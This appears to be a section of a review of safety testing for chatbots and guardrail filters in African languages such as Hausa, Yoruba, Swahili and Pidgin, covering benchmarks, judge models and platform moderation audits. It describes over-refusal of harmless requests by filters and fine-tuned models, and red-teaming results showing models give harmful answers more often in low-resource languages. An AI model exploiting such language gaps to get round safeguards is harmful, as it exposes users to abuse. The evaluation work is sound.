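### Safe and unsafe requests in AfriGuard

*AfriGuard* tests a simpler decision, whether a user's request is safe. It covers 10 African languages, again including Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili.

The team defined ten categories of harm, such as fraud, privacy violations, political manipulation, and hate and harassment. Grok 3, a model from xAI, then wrote scenarios in English for each category and group of countries. The team chose Grok partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics. Native speakers checked that the scenarios were plausible.

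For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones. One scenario concerns fake charities that collect money for refugees in eastern Congo. In a harmless request, the user asks how to register a charity there, and in a harmful one, the user asks for a scam email in the name of the UN refugee agency. This design is sensible because a filter can't do well just by flagging words such as "refugee".

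Three native speakers per language labelled the English requests. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, which annotators checked and corrected. The test sets have 996 requests each in Hausa and Yoruba, and 982 in Swahili. The Hausa and Yoruba sets are probably translations of the same English requests, since the team lists the same five countries for both languages. If so, the two languages are easy to compare, but few of the scenarios are likely to be specific to Hausa or Yoruba speakers.

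The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which requests were safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 in Hausa and Swahili and 1.00 in Yoruba. The requests were probably easy to judge, because the team had told Grok to write either benign requests or highly dangerous and illegal ones. Real requests are often less clear. Someone who asks for help writing a stern message to a former partner about an unpaid debt could want ordinary advice or help with intimidation.

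Many guardrail models did badly even on these easy cases. Scores are weighted F1, and random guessing would score about 50 because about half the requests are harmful. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. Google's ShieldGemma 9B scored 53.1, higher than its 27-billion-parameter version. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6, the highest of the open models. Closed models from the large AI companies generally did well too, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English.

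These figures are averages over ten languages with very different amounts of text online. A large web collection that the team used as a guide has about 2,400 megabytes of text in Swahili, 630 in Hausa, 239 in Yoruba and 5 in Wolof. Scores in Swahili could be well above the average, so operators should not use the average as an estimate for any one language.

AfriGuard contains another misleading gap between English and African-language scores. The smaller AfriqueQwen3.5 4B scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, but its English score was only 41.8, worse than guessing.

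### Missed harm, over-flagging and the type of risk

Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests in African languages. The other guardrail models, including ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and DynaGuard, were more likely to flag harmless ones. Closed models made far fewer errors of either kind.

If a safety filter blocks a harmless request, the chatbot cannot answer it. A Yoruba speaker who asks how to report a scam, for example, might get a refusal with no explanation. The chatbot may still refuse a harmful request that the filter misses.

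Some of the over-flagging could come from the test itself. *AfriGuard* averages results over five prompts for most models, and one of these prompts instructs the model to answer "unsafe" when it is unsure. The same prompt also lists phrases such as "step-by-step" and "secretly" as possible signs of harm. An evaluator could check this by comparing false-alarm rates across the five prompts.

All the models did much worse at choosing among the ten categories. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had the best average F1 across the categories in African languages, at about 54, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 50. Claude Opus 5 reached 85 on intellectual property, but no model got above 17 on ethical and moral risk, which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. No guardrail model averaged more than 33, and many averaged below 10.

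A score below 10 on ten categories is no better than guessing. Some guardrail models may have scored this low because they learned a different list of categories in training and could not follow the instruction to use a new one. They might do better if an evaluator matched their categories to AfriGuard's.

An operator that only needs to block requests can ignore most cases where the filter puts a request in the wrong category. The category matters more when it determines what happens next, for example if the chatbot gives a helpline number to someone who describes sexual exploitation.

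### Why general models did better

General language models beat most specialized guardrail models on both benchmarks. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that a general model learns to interpret many kinds of instructions from its varied training data, while training only for safety makes a model less flexible.

Age and size probably explain part of the difference. AfriGuard compares general models from 2026 with guardrail models such as ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which date from 2024. DeepSeek-3.1 has 671 billion parameters, while Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion.

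Comparing guardrail models with the general models they were built from removes most of this problem. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.1 scored 32 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on the fully localized version of UbuntuGuard and 46 points higher in English. The gap was larger in English, so a loss of African-language ability is unlikely to be the main cause. Llama Guard's fixed categories are also poorly suited to a test that uses custom rules.

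OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which does read policies, performs better. It beat the general model of the same size in four of six comparisons, across two sizes and three language settings. Its only large loss was at 120 billion parameters with everything localized, where it scored 52.0 against the general model's 64.6. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this loss to safety training that fits English patterns too closely, but they did not test that explanation. It would also have to account for why the 20-billion-parameter version beat its general counterpart in the same setting.

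So specialized training is not necessarily harmful. An operator is better off with a model that can apply a written policy and handles the language well, whether or not its developer calls it a guardrail model.

### Small filters

Large models are expensive to run on every message, so the AfriGuard team also trained a filter with only 270 million parameters. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR on AfriGuard's training requests and on a larger English-only set covering 40 countries. They trained one copy to separate safe from unsafe requests and another to classify requests into the ten categories.

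*AfriGuard* describes the small filter as competitive with much larger models on both tasks. The direct comparison is with ShieldGemma 9B, which is about 33 times its size, but whose 53.1 on safe and unsafe requests is a low score to beat. The small filter also had an advantage because Grok wrote its training requests from the same kind of instructions as the test requests, so it had already seen their style, though not the test scenarios. A test on messages from real users would show how much of its performance depends on that style.

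The same caution applies to a related experiment with Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model from Cohere. Training it on AfriGuard requests paired with suitable answers or refusals raised its weighted F1 on safe and unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. Adding explicit safety labels to the training examples gave 86.4, so the labels didn't help on this task.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages without collecting data in each. They grouped the languages by how similarly XLM-R, a multilingual model, represents them. They translated an English safety dataset into 12 other languages spread across the groups, including Swahili, and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13. Hausa was not among the 13, so the model's Hausa scores depend on transfer from other languages.

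The smaller version of the filter had an average F1 of 79.1 in Hausa and 83.7 in English. The larger version scored 83.9 and 86.3. Bansal and Mishra, who work for the AI security company Repello AI, present results like these as evidence of strong transfer.

However, the averages cover six tests, some of which contain only harmful requests. A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on those. JailbreakBench is more informative because its standard set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. On the Hausa version, the smaller filter scored 66.4 and the larger one 71.5. If Bansal and Mishra used the standard set, the smaller filter was no more useful there than blocking every request. XLM-R had no Yoruba or Pidgin in its pre-training, so the Hausa results may overstate how well the filters work in those languages.

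### How translation filtering changed the Yoruba test

Poor translations can make a filter look worse than it is, so Abdullahi and colleagues removed many of them. They scored each translation with a GPT-based tool and kept a policy and conversation pair only if both scored above 70. They chose this threshold after one native speaker of each of four languages had checked 20 pairs.

| Language | Average score, conversations | Average score, policies | Pairs before filtering | Pairs after |
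|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 97.0 | 93.3 | 435 | 435 |
| Hausa | 93.3 | 66.4 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 92.4 | 54.3 | 317 | 144 |

The filter removed 173 of the 317 Yoruba pairs, or 55%, and none of the Swahili ones. The translated policies caused most of the removals, since the Yoruba conversations scored well on average.

Removing bad translations was reasonable, but it left only 144 of the 317 Yoruba pairs, which makes the Yoruba results less precise. If half of the 144 pairs are violations and a model catches 80% of those 72, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 89%. With all 317 pairs, the range would have been about 74% to 86%.

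The remaining pairs are also probably easier than the ones the filter removed. Rules that Google Translate handles well are likely to be short, plainly worded and free of local terms, and other language models may handle them better too. The Yoruba test contains only the best-translated 45% of its pairs, while the Swahili test contains all of its pairs, so the true difference between the two languages could be larger than the difference in scores.

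The filter was stricter than necessary for the setting with an English policy. That setting doesn't use the translated policy, so a bad Yoruba translation of the policy is no reason to discard a good Yoruba conversation. Filtering on the conversation alone would probably have kept most of the 317 pairs.

Another weakness is that a language model did the scoring. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* warns that automated judges cannot yet replace native speakers in Yoruba and Pidgin. The warning is about judging chatbot answers, but a model that misreads Yoruba answers may also misjudge Yoruba translations. A Yoruba speaker checked only 20 pairs, too few to measure how often this happened.

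Abdullahi and colleagues did not score the 1,852 Yoruba training entries. If these are similar to the test pairs, more than half would fail the same check, so anyone training a filter on them should clean them first.

### What translated requests leave out

Translation affects the measured gap between languages. AfriGuard's African-language requests are translated from English, so a lower score in Hausa could reflect the filter's weaker Hausa, a clumsy translation or both. Asking Hausa speakers to label the Hausa versions without seeing the English would help separate these causes. If people also made more mistakes on the Hausa text than on the English, the translation would explain some of the gap.

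The translated text is also tidier than what people type. AfriGuard instructs annotators to reject translations with missing or incorrect accents and dots, but many Yoruba speakers leave these marks out online. An evaluator could remove the marks from the test requests and run the filter again with very little effort. Neither benchmark was designed to test code-mixing, such as a request that starts in Yoruba and ends in English.

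Some evidence from other languages suggests that filters do worse on less tidy text. *SingGuard* (2026) compares results on parallel prompts, which have the same content in every language, with results on toxic prompts collected in several languages. Many filters scored 15 to 35 points lower on the collected prompts. One version of Qwen3Guard fell from 84 to 52, and WildGuard from 77 to 55. The two sets also contain different kinds of harm, so translation may not explain the whole drop. Bansal and Mishra likewise found that their larger filter scored only 57 on a naturally collected set of culturally specific examples, and they acknowledge that translated tests limit what their results can show.

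Harassment is a small part of both benchmarks. Hate speech was the theme of 470 of the 6,210 questions (7.6%) used to build UbuntuGuard. At that rate, its Yoruba test would have about 11 pairs about hate speech. In AfriGuard, hate, harassment and discrimination together are one of ten categories. If the categories were equally common, its Yoruba test would have about 50 harmful requests in this category.

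The gpt-oss-safeguard 120B model scored 81.5 on UbuntuGuard with an English policy, but missed most of the Swahili abuse in the *ALTO* test, which came from real messages and posts. The tasks differ, but the *ALTO* result is more relevant to an operator worried about harassment.

Neither benchmark covers Nigerian Pidgin, and nobody appears to have published a guardrail benchmark that does.

Zhao and colleagues built a test without translation. They took rules from AI regulations in their original languages and had models write the requests directly in those languages. The test covers 13 language settings, none from sub-Saharan Africa. The text is still machine-written, and human annotators agreed with the machine-made labels only 81.6% of the time. Models write less well in Hausa and Yoruba, so native speakers would need to write the requests or correct them heavily. The Amplify Initiative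 is a possible starting point, because its specialists wrote questions in seven languages and UbuntuGuard used only the English ones.

### What AI companies report

AI companies test their models before release, but their published results may not cover these languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.7% of the requests when testers gave it no additional instructions, and with 99.5% under the instructions used in Anthropic's consumer app. Both figures combine all seven languages and were measured without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. They provide no direct evidence about Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili or Pidgin.

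Yoruba does appear in a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, on which Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. That average could hide a serious weakness in Yoruba, because a model that scored only 60% in Yoruba and averaged 94.8% in the other 41 languages would also average 94.0% overall. The test also doesn't measure whether the model recognises harmful requests in Yoruba.

Anthropic could fill this gap by running the same requests in more languages and publishing the results for each language separately. Native speakers would need to prepare the requests carefully, and the set should include harmless requests to show whether the model refuses them too.

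## Telling refusal from failure to understand

A chatbot that rarely gives harmful answers in a language may simply be bad at the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of harmful requests in English but only 11% in Yoruba. However, it refused none of the Yoruba requests, and native speakers judged that it had understood only 8% of them. It sometimes just repeated the question.

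*AfriGuard* uses the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a chatbot fails to help with a harmful request because its answer is garbled, incomplete, off-topic or in the wrong language, rather than because it refused. This protection may disappear when a better version of the model understands the same request. People with ordinary questions also get garbled answers.

### Scoring four things separately

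An evaluator can separate the two cases by asking four questions about each answer:

- **Refusal:** Does the answer clearly decline the request or redirect the user to something safe?
- **Harm:** Does it contain help that someone could use to cause harm, even if it starts with a warning?
- **Comprehension:** Does it show that the model understood the request?
- **Language quality:** Could a native speaker easily read it, in the language of the request?

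If a model clearly refuses a Hausa request in English, it passes on refusal and comprehension but fails on language quality. An answer that only repeats the question passes on harm but fails on everything else. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses whatever it doesn't understand will refuse many of them.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 harmful requests, and each gives 10 harmful answers. The first refuses 85 requests and garbles five, while the second refuses five and garbles 85. Both have a harm rate of 10%. A more revealing figure leaves out the garbled answers:

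harm among clear answers = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)

The first chatbot gave harmful answers to 10 of the 95 requests it understood, or 11%, and the second to 10 of the 15 it understood, or 67%. If the second chatbot learned the language and treated the remaining requests the same way, about two thirds of its answers would be harmful.

### Six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

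The Yoruba and Pidgin study used 400 harmful requests in each language and in English, covering hateful or abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, while a native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin from scratch. Two native speakers per language rated the answers and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.64 on every measure for every model.

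The published scores come from a 30% sample of the answers, 120 per model and language, so they can be off by up to nine percentage points. Each cell gives the percentage of requests the model refused, then the percentage it answered harmfully, then the percentage it understood.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 13 / 98 | 55 / 6 / 92 | 67 / 12 / 98 |
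| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 18 / 50 | 1 / 41 / 72 | 37 / 23 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 16 / 74 | 0 / 31 / 31 | 36 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 34 / 82 | 0 / 11 / 8 | 8 / 46 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 13 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 27 / 28 / 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 60 / 68 | 0 / 25 / 28 | 4 / 48 / 52 |

Qwen3 32B had the lowest harm rate in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood almost none of the requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 6% and was the only model whose low rate reflected real safety, since it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half. GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests but refused only 1%, and its harm rate in Yoruba was more than twice its rate in English.

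A model can understand a harmful request in Pidgin and still fail to refuse it. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, probably because so much of Pidgin's vocabulary comes from English, but its harm rate was 28%, compared with 13% in English. Both Llama models also gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English.

The models gave harmful answers to 22% of requests for hateful or abusive language in English and 21% in Yoruba. But they understood 77% of these requests in English and only 33% in Yoruba, so the similar rates don't mean the models were equally safe in both languages.

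Some of the comprehension scores are doubtful. GPT-4o mini scored 50% for comprehension of the English requests, but it surely understood more than that. It refused 47% of them, so the raters may have marked many of its refusals as showing no comprehension. They can't have done the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% and scored 98% for comprehension. Rating guidelines should state whether a plain refusal counts as understanding.

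In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B also gave more harmful answers than answers that showed it understood the request, so at least a few answers were harmful without showing comprehension, possibly because the model repeated hateful words from the request. Evaluators therefore can't assume that every garbled answer is harmless.

### Why refusal rates reach 100% in Hausa

Some tests count every answer without harmful content as a refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 500 harmful requests in Hausa. All five had a refusal rate of 100%, including the original model, which had no Hausa safety training.

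Gemini classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and garbled text counted as safe. When asked how to steal from a shop, the original model rambled about the shop instead of declining. In a separate rating of language quality, Gemini rated 96.2% of the original model's "refusals" as low quality.

The team then trained the model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate good answers to harmful requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The team tried both stages with 3,000 examples that people had corrected, and again after adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. The quality score below is the share of high-quality answers plus half the share of medium-quality ones. The last two columns come from 200 harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

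| Version | "Refusal" rate | Quality of refusals | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 examples | 100 | 23.8 | 40.5 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 examples | 100 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 23.5 |

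Fine-tuning made the refusals more readable, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The versions then trained with DPO score almost the same as the original model on every measure, and some of their published answers are nearly identical to its answers. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model more precisely when to refuse, but DPO may have undone most of the fine-tuning, a simpler explanation that fits the scores at least as well.

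No native speakers rated the answers, and the judge, Gemini, made mistakes. One fine-tuned version described *dahu*, a Hausa millet dish, as an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated this answer helpful and high quality, presumably because it was fluent. The same version at first declined to answer the question about stealing but then suggested workarounds, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 100%.

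### AfriGuard's judged answers

*AfriGuard* avoids this ceiling by telling its judge not to give credit for accidental safety. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 2,500 answers per model to harmful and harmless requests. It rated safety, cultural understanding and language quality separately, and the team converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The table shows averages across AfriGuard's ten African languages and for English translations of the same requests.

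| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

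A model's safety score falls when it gives harmful help, but also when it garbles an answer or refuses a harmless request, so Llama's score of 32 doesn't mean that two thirds of its answers were harmful. The judge sorted the answers into harmful help, proper refusals, unjustified refusals and incidental non-assistance. The team shows the results only as a chart, though it reports that incidental non-assistance was frequent. The exact shares would be more useful to an operator than the average score, because harmful help and garbled text require different fixes.

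Using a model as judge is cheap and spares people from reading thousands of harmful answers, but many models often fail to return a judgment. In a trial, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed or declined to judge 71% of the answers to harmful requests in African languages, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Missing judgments could also distort the results, because a judge that skips the most harmful answers makes the model being tested look safer.

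Three reviewers per language checked a sample of the judge's labels. They agreed with its label for the type of behaviour in 96% of cases in Swahili, 92% in Amharic and 90% in Yoruba, and with its combined label for safety and language quality in 94%, 95% and 87% respectively. No Hausa speakers took part. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding whether they agreed with it, which tends to produce higher agreement than labelling from scratch. They didn't check the scores in the table. Another reason for caution is that the judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.6 Luna, which came first.

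### Refusal detectors and fine-tuning

AfriGuard also presents a small detector trained to read a request and its answer and decide whether the answer is a refusal. It scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. But in AfriGuard's data, every harmful request comes with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer, so a detector could score well by judging only the request. A fairer test would include harmful requests with harmful or garbled answers, and harmless requests that a chatbot wrongly refused.

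Fine-tuning on AfriGuard's requests and answers improved small models' responses. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's safety score in African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9, and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0. For Tiny Aya Earth, safety rose from 50.3 to 68.7 and language quality from 35.3 to 47.3. The AfriGuard paper reports that proper refusals and redirections replaced garbled answers.

The gains depended on the training format. When the training examples also contained safety labels, AfriqueQwen's safety score fell to 38.5 and its language quality score to 19.1, while Tiny Aya Earth still improved. Even without the labels, training lowered AfriqueQwen's cultural understanding score from 58.2 to 47.8. Most of the training answers were in English, and the African-language ones were translated from English, which may have contributed to this drop.

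### The joint test by national AI safety institutes

Around the start of 2025, government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and several other members of an international network tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which model got which score. An answer was "acceptable" if it was both safe and relevant, so off-topic text should not have passed.

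On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories of harm, so one model's results are weak evidence of how another will perform.

The Kenyan team found that models repeated the request or answered a different question more often when prompted in Swahili than in English. Some answers to Swahili prompts mixed Swahili with English, and others were entirely in English. Sometimes a model refused a request in English but gave partial help in Swahili before refusing. Counting only whether an answer contains a refusal would miss that partial help, so harm needs its own score.

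Here too, people checked the labels of a model acting as judge. It once labelled an answer starting *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. Across the languages, its most common error was to accept an answer that gave a warning and then harmful information. Its labels differed from human ones in more than 5% of cases in six languages, not including Swahili, and the highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese. However, the Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's results, which may have made them more likely to agree. Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for off-topic, meaningless and mixed-language answers.

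### What happens as models improve

Better language ability could make a chatbot more dangerous if the model loses the accidental safety of not understanding harmful requests before developers have taught it to refuse them in that language. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test this because it compares several generations of models on harmful requests in English and seven African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected (neither a refusal nor useful). All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores using the formula for harm among clear answers.

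| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, African languages | Harm among clear answers, English | Harm among clear answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 41 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 17 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 44.0 | 3 | 4 |
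| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 15 | 43 |

GPT-3.5 seemed about as safe in African languages as in English, but only because it deflected 44% of the African-language requests. GPT-4o deflected far fewer, and its harm rates in African languages and English differed by seven percentage points. Its harm rate in African languages was still lower than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-5.2's was lower again. The newer GPT models refused more requests as their language ability improved, so losing the accidental safety of deflection did not make them more harmful overall.

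This does not happen with every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more than twice as often in African languages as in English, while Grok 4.3 gave them less often. Deflection is also an imperfect sign of poor comprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of requests even in English, which it understands, so many of its deflections may be a way of refusing. The judge's labels matched native speakers' labels less well in languages with less training data, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

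When larger models avoid giving a harmful answer, it is generally because they refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while about half either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer. In larger open models and in closed models, refusals were the largest group in every language tested. The same may be true in African languages, but the study's results for Chinese and Hindi can't establish that.

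Some models may recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, but 43.9% in six languages including Swahili and Yoruba. Yet a measurement of the models' internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests well in most languages. This signal was weaker in the six languages and less often reached the level at which the models refuse.

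The signal may partly reflect a few recognisable words, so it doesn't prove that the models understood the whole request. But if Aziz and colleagues are right, teaching a model more Yoruba won't necessarily make it refuse more often. Developers would also need to check that it refuses requests it recognises as harmful.

GPT-5.6 Luna's results on AfriGuard are the best evidence that a model can be both fluent and safe in these languages. It scored 97 for safety and 86 for language quality, so garbled text can't explain much of its safety score. Gemma 4 31B and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B have almost the same language quality in African languages, but Gemma's safety score is 13 points higher, so safety doesn't depend on language ability alone.

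The riskiest models are probably those that understand a language well enough to help with harmful requests but don't reliably refuse them. An operator replacing such a model can give the new version the harmful requests that the old one misunderstood and count how many it refuses. If the new version gives harmful answers to many of them, the old version's low harm rate was partly due to misunderstanding.

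## Auditing platforms and ready-made tools from outside

Outsiders can't run the private classifiers of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X on a labelled test set, so they study these systems indirectly. They can run public tools on local posts, submit test advertisements, check which posts disappear, follow appeals, search a platform as an ordinary user would, and interview moderators and users.

### Public tools on Ethiopian posts

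*From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three classifiers on posts in Amharic and Oromo, the two most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia. The posts came from public pages and accounts on Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025, a period that included the Tigray war. Two people labelled 951 posts, of which 838 were usable (470 in Amharic and 368 in Oromo). About 71% of the usable posts were hateful.

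Google's Perspective API rejected every post in its original language, so Chala gave it English translations made by people. Chala fine-tuned the second classifier, AfroXLMR, on AfriHate's Amharic tweets. The third, Amharic mBERT, works only in Amharic.

| Classifier | Language | Hateful posts missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, translated text | Amharic | 89% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
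| Perspective API, translated text | Oromo | 91% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 36% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR | Oromo | 83% | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 44% | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Perspective API returned no score for 95 of the hateful posts. If those count as missed, it found 52 of 597, or 9%, which is slightly worse than the table suggests. It raised no false alarms, so the threshold was probably high, and a lower one would have caught more. Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably made every classifier miss more hate than it would in practice.

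AfriHate includes Oromo tweets, as Chala's article mentions, but elsewhere in the article Chala writes that it has none and blames the poor Oromo result on a lack of training data. The 83% therefore measures how badly a model trained on Amharic transfers to Oromo, which also uses a different script. A classifier trained on AfriHate's Oromo tweets might do much better.

Chala concludes that the classifiers mostly err by missing hate and rarely flag posts that aren't hateful. But their precision is high partly because only 139 of the Amharic posts were not hateful. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of these (14%) and Amharic mBERT flagged 29 (21%). Flagging every Amharic post would have given an F1 of 0.83, higher than either classifier's.

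On ordinary traffic, a false-alarm rate of 14% would send moderators a large number of harmless posts. The real rate would probably be lower, because most of the false alarms were on counterspeech, meaning posts that challenge hate and often repeat the words they object to. Counterspeech accounted for 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false alarms and 20 of Amharic mBERT's 29. Deploying these classifiers would therefore risk silencing people who argue against hate.

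An audit like this is good evidence of what a newspaper or small forum could set up for itself, but it can't measure the platforms' own classifiers, which may be better or worse.

### Test advertisements

An auditor can use advertisements to test a platform's review process without exposing the public to abuse. The auditor submits an ad that breaks the platform's rules, schedules it for a later date, records whether the platform approves it, and deletes it before it appears.

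Fortune (2023) reported in December that the campaign group Global Witness and South Africa's Legal Resources Centre had used this method with real abuse of women journalists. The two groups corrected the grammar, illustrated the text with video and submitted ten ads each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. The ads compared women to vermin, for example, or called for people to beat or kill them.

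Facebook and TikTok approved all 40 ads within a day. YouTube also approved all 40 but restricted the audience for 21 of them. X stopped only two ads, both in English. The X result is harder to interpret because the ads stayed marked as "scheduled", and X stopped the two only after the testers had published three unrelated ads. X may not have reviewed the other 38 at all.

The test shows a serious failure, but it gives little evidence of a gap between languages, since nearly all the English ads were approved too. Ten ads per language is also a small sample. A platform that rejected a quarter of such ads would still approve all ten about 6% of the time.

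Submitting test ads reveals only a platform's final decision. TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged the ads and that a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. If that is true, better detection would not have helped, but outsiders can't check this account. Platforms may also review ads differently from ordinary posts. Meta pointed out that it can review an ad again once it is running.

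A stronger test would also include harmless ads in each language, such as one promoting a helpline for abused women, to check for over-flagging. An earlier test by Global Witness (2023) used ads inciting violence against foreigners in the same four languages, and Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved every one. Neither test covered Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa or Swahili.

### Which posts disappear

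Researchers can also record posts soon after they appear and check later whether they are still online. For their 2026 moderation study, Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their labelled tweets from September 2022 after five months. In the eight languages they studied, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

The other 20.4% had disappeared. Twitter's data doesn't show whether the company or the user deleted a tweet, but it does show which accounts Twitter suspended, and 8.6% of the hateful tweets disappeared because of those suspensions. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of them, though it may have suspended some of the accounts for reasons other than hate.

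People also delete neutral tweets, so these provide a baseline. Hateful tweets were 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, depending on the statistical controls. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Most of the missing hateful tweets had probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to hate. Explicit calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hate, although there were too few to rule out a modest difference.

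This method misses anything a platform removes before the first recording, which in this study came about ten minutes after posting. Twitter also changed owners during the five months, so the figures are a poor guide to X today. The eight languages don't include Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa or Swahili. Repeating the study would be difficult now that X has ended free academic access.

Companies publish removal totals, but these are weak evidence of accuracy. Chamisa reports that TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or more mistakes. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts in Swahili, mostly about politics, lost his TikTok account in February 2025. TikTok restored it after he appealed, but he never found out why he had lost it.

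### An Igbo video that Meta treated as English

An appeal can reveal more when an outside body has the right to ask questions. In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two injured men whom a crowd had apparently beaten for having sex with each other. Everyone in it speaks Igbo, one of Nigeria's major languages, but the user added an English caption mocking the men. The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* describes what happened next:

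1. Meta's software identified the post as English because of the caption and sent it to English-speaking reviewers.
2. By February 2024, 92 users had reported the post 112 times. Two reviewers decided that it broke no rules.
3. A user appealed, and a third reviewer also left the post up.
4. The user went to the Oversight Board. Meta removed the post in May 2024, after about five months and 3.6 million views.
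5. While answering the Board's questions, Meta first identified the language as Swahili.

The wrong language label was probably only part of the problem. The men's injuries were visible, and the reviewers could read the caption. Meta says the reviewers considered only a bullying rule that applies when the person reporting a post also appears in it. Igbo speakers who considered only that rule might have made the same mistake, though they would have understood that one man gave his name and appeared to confess under pressure.

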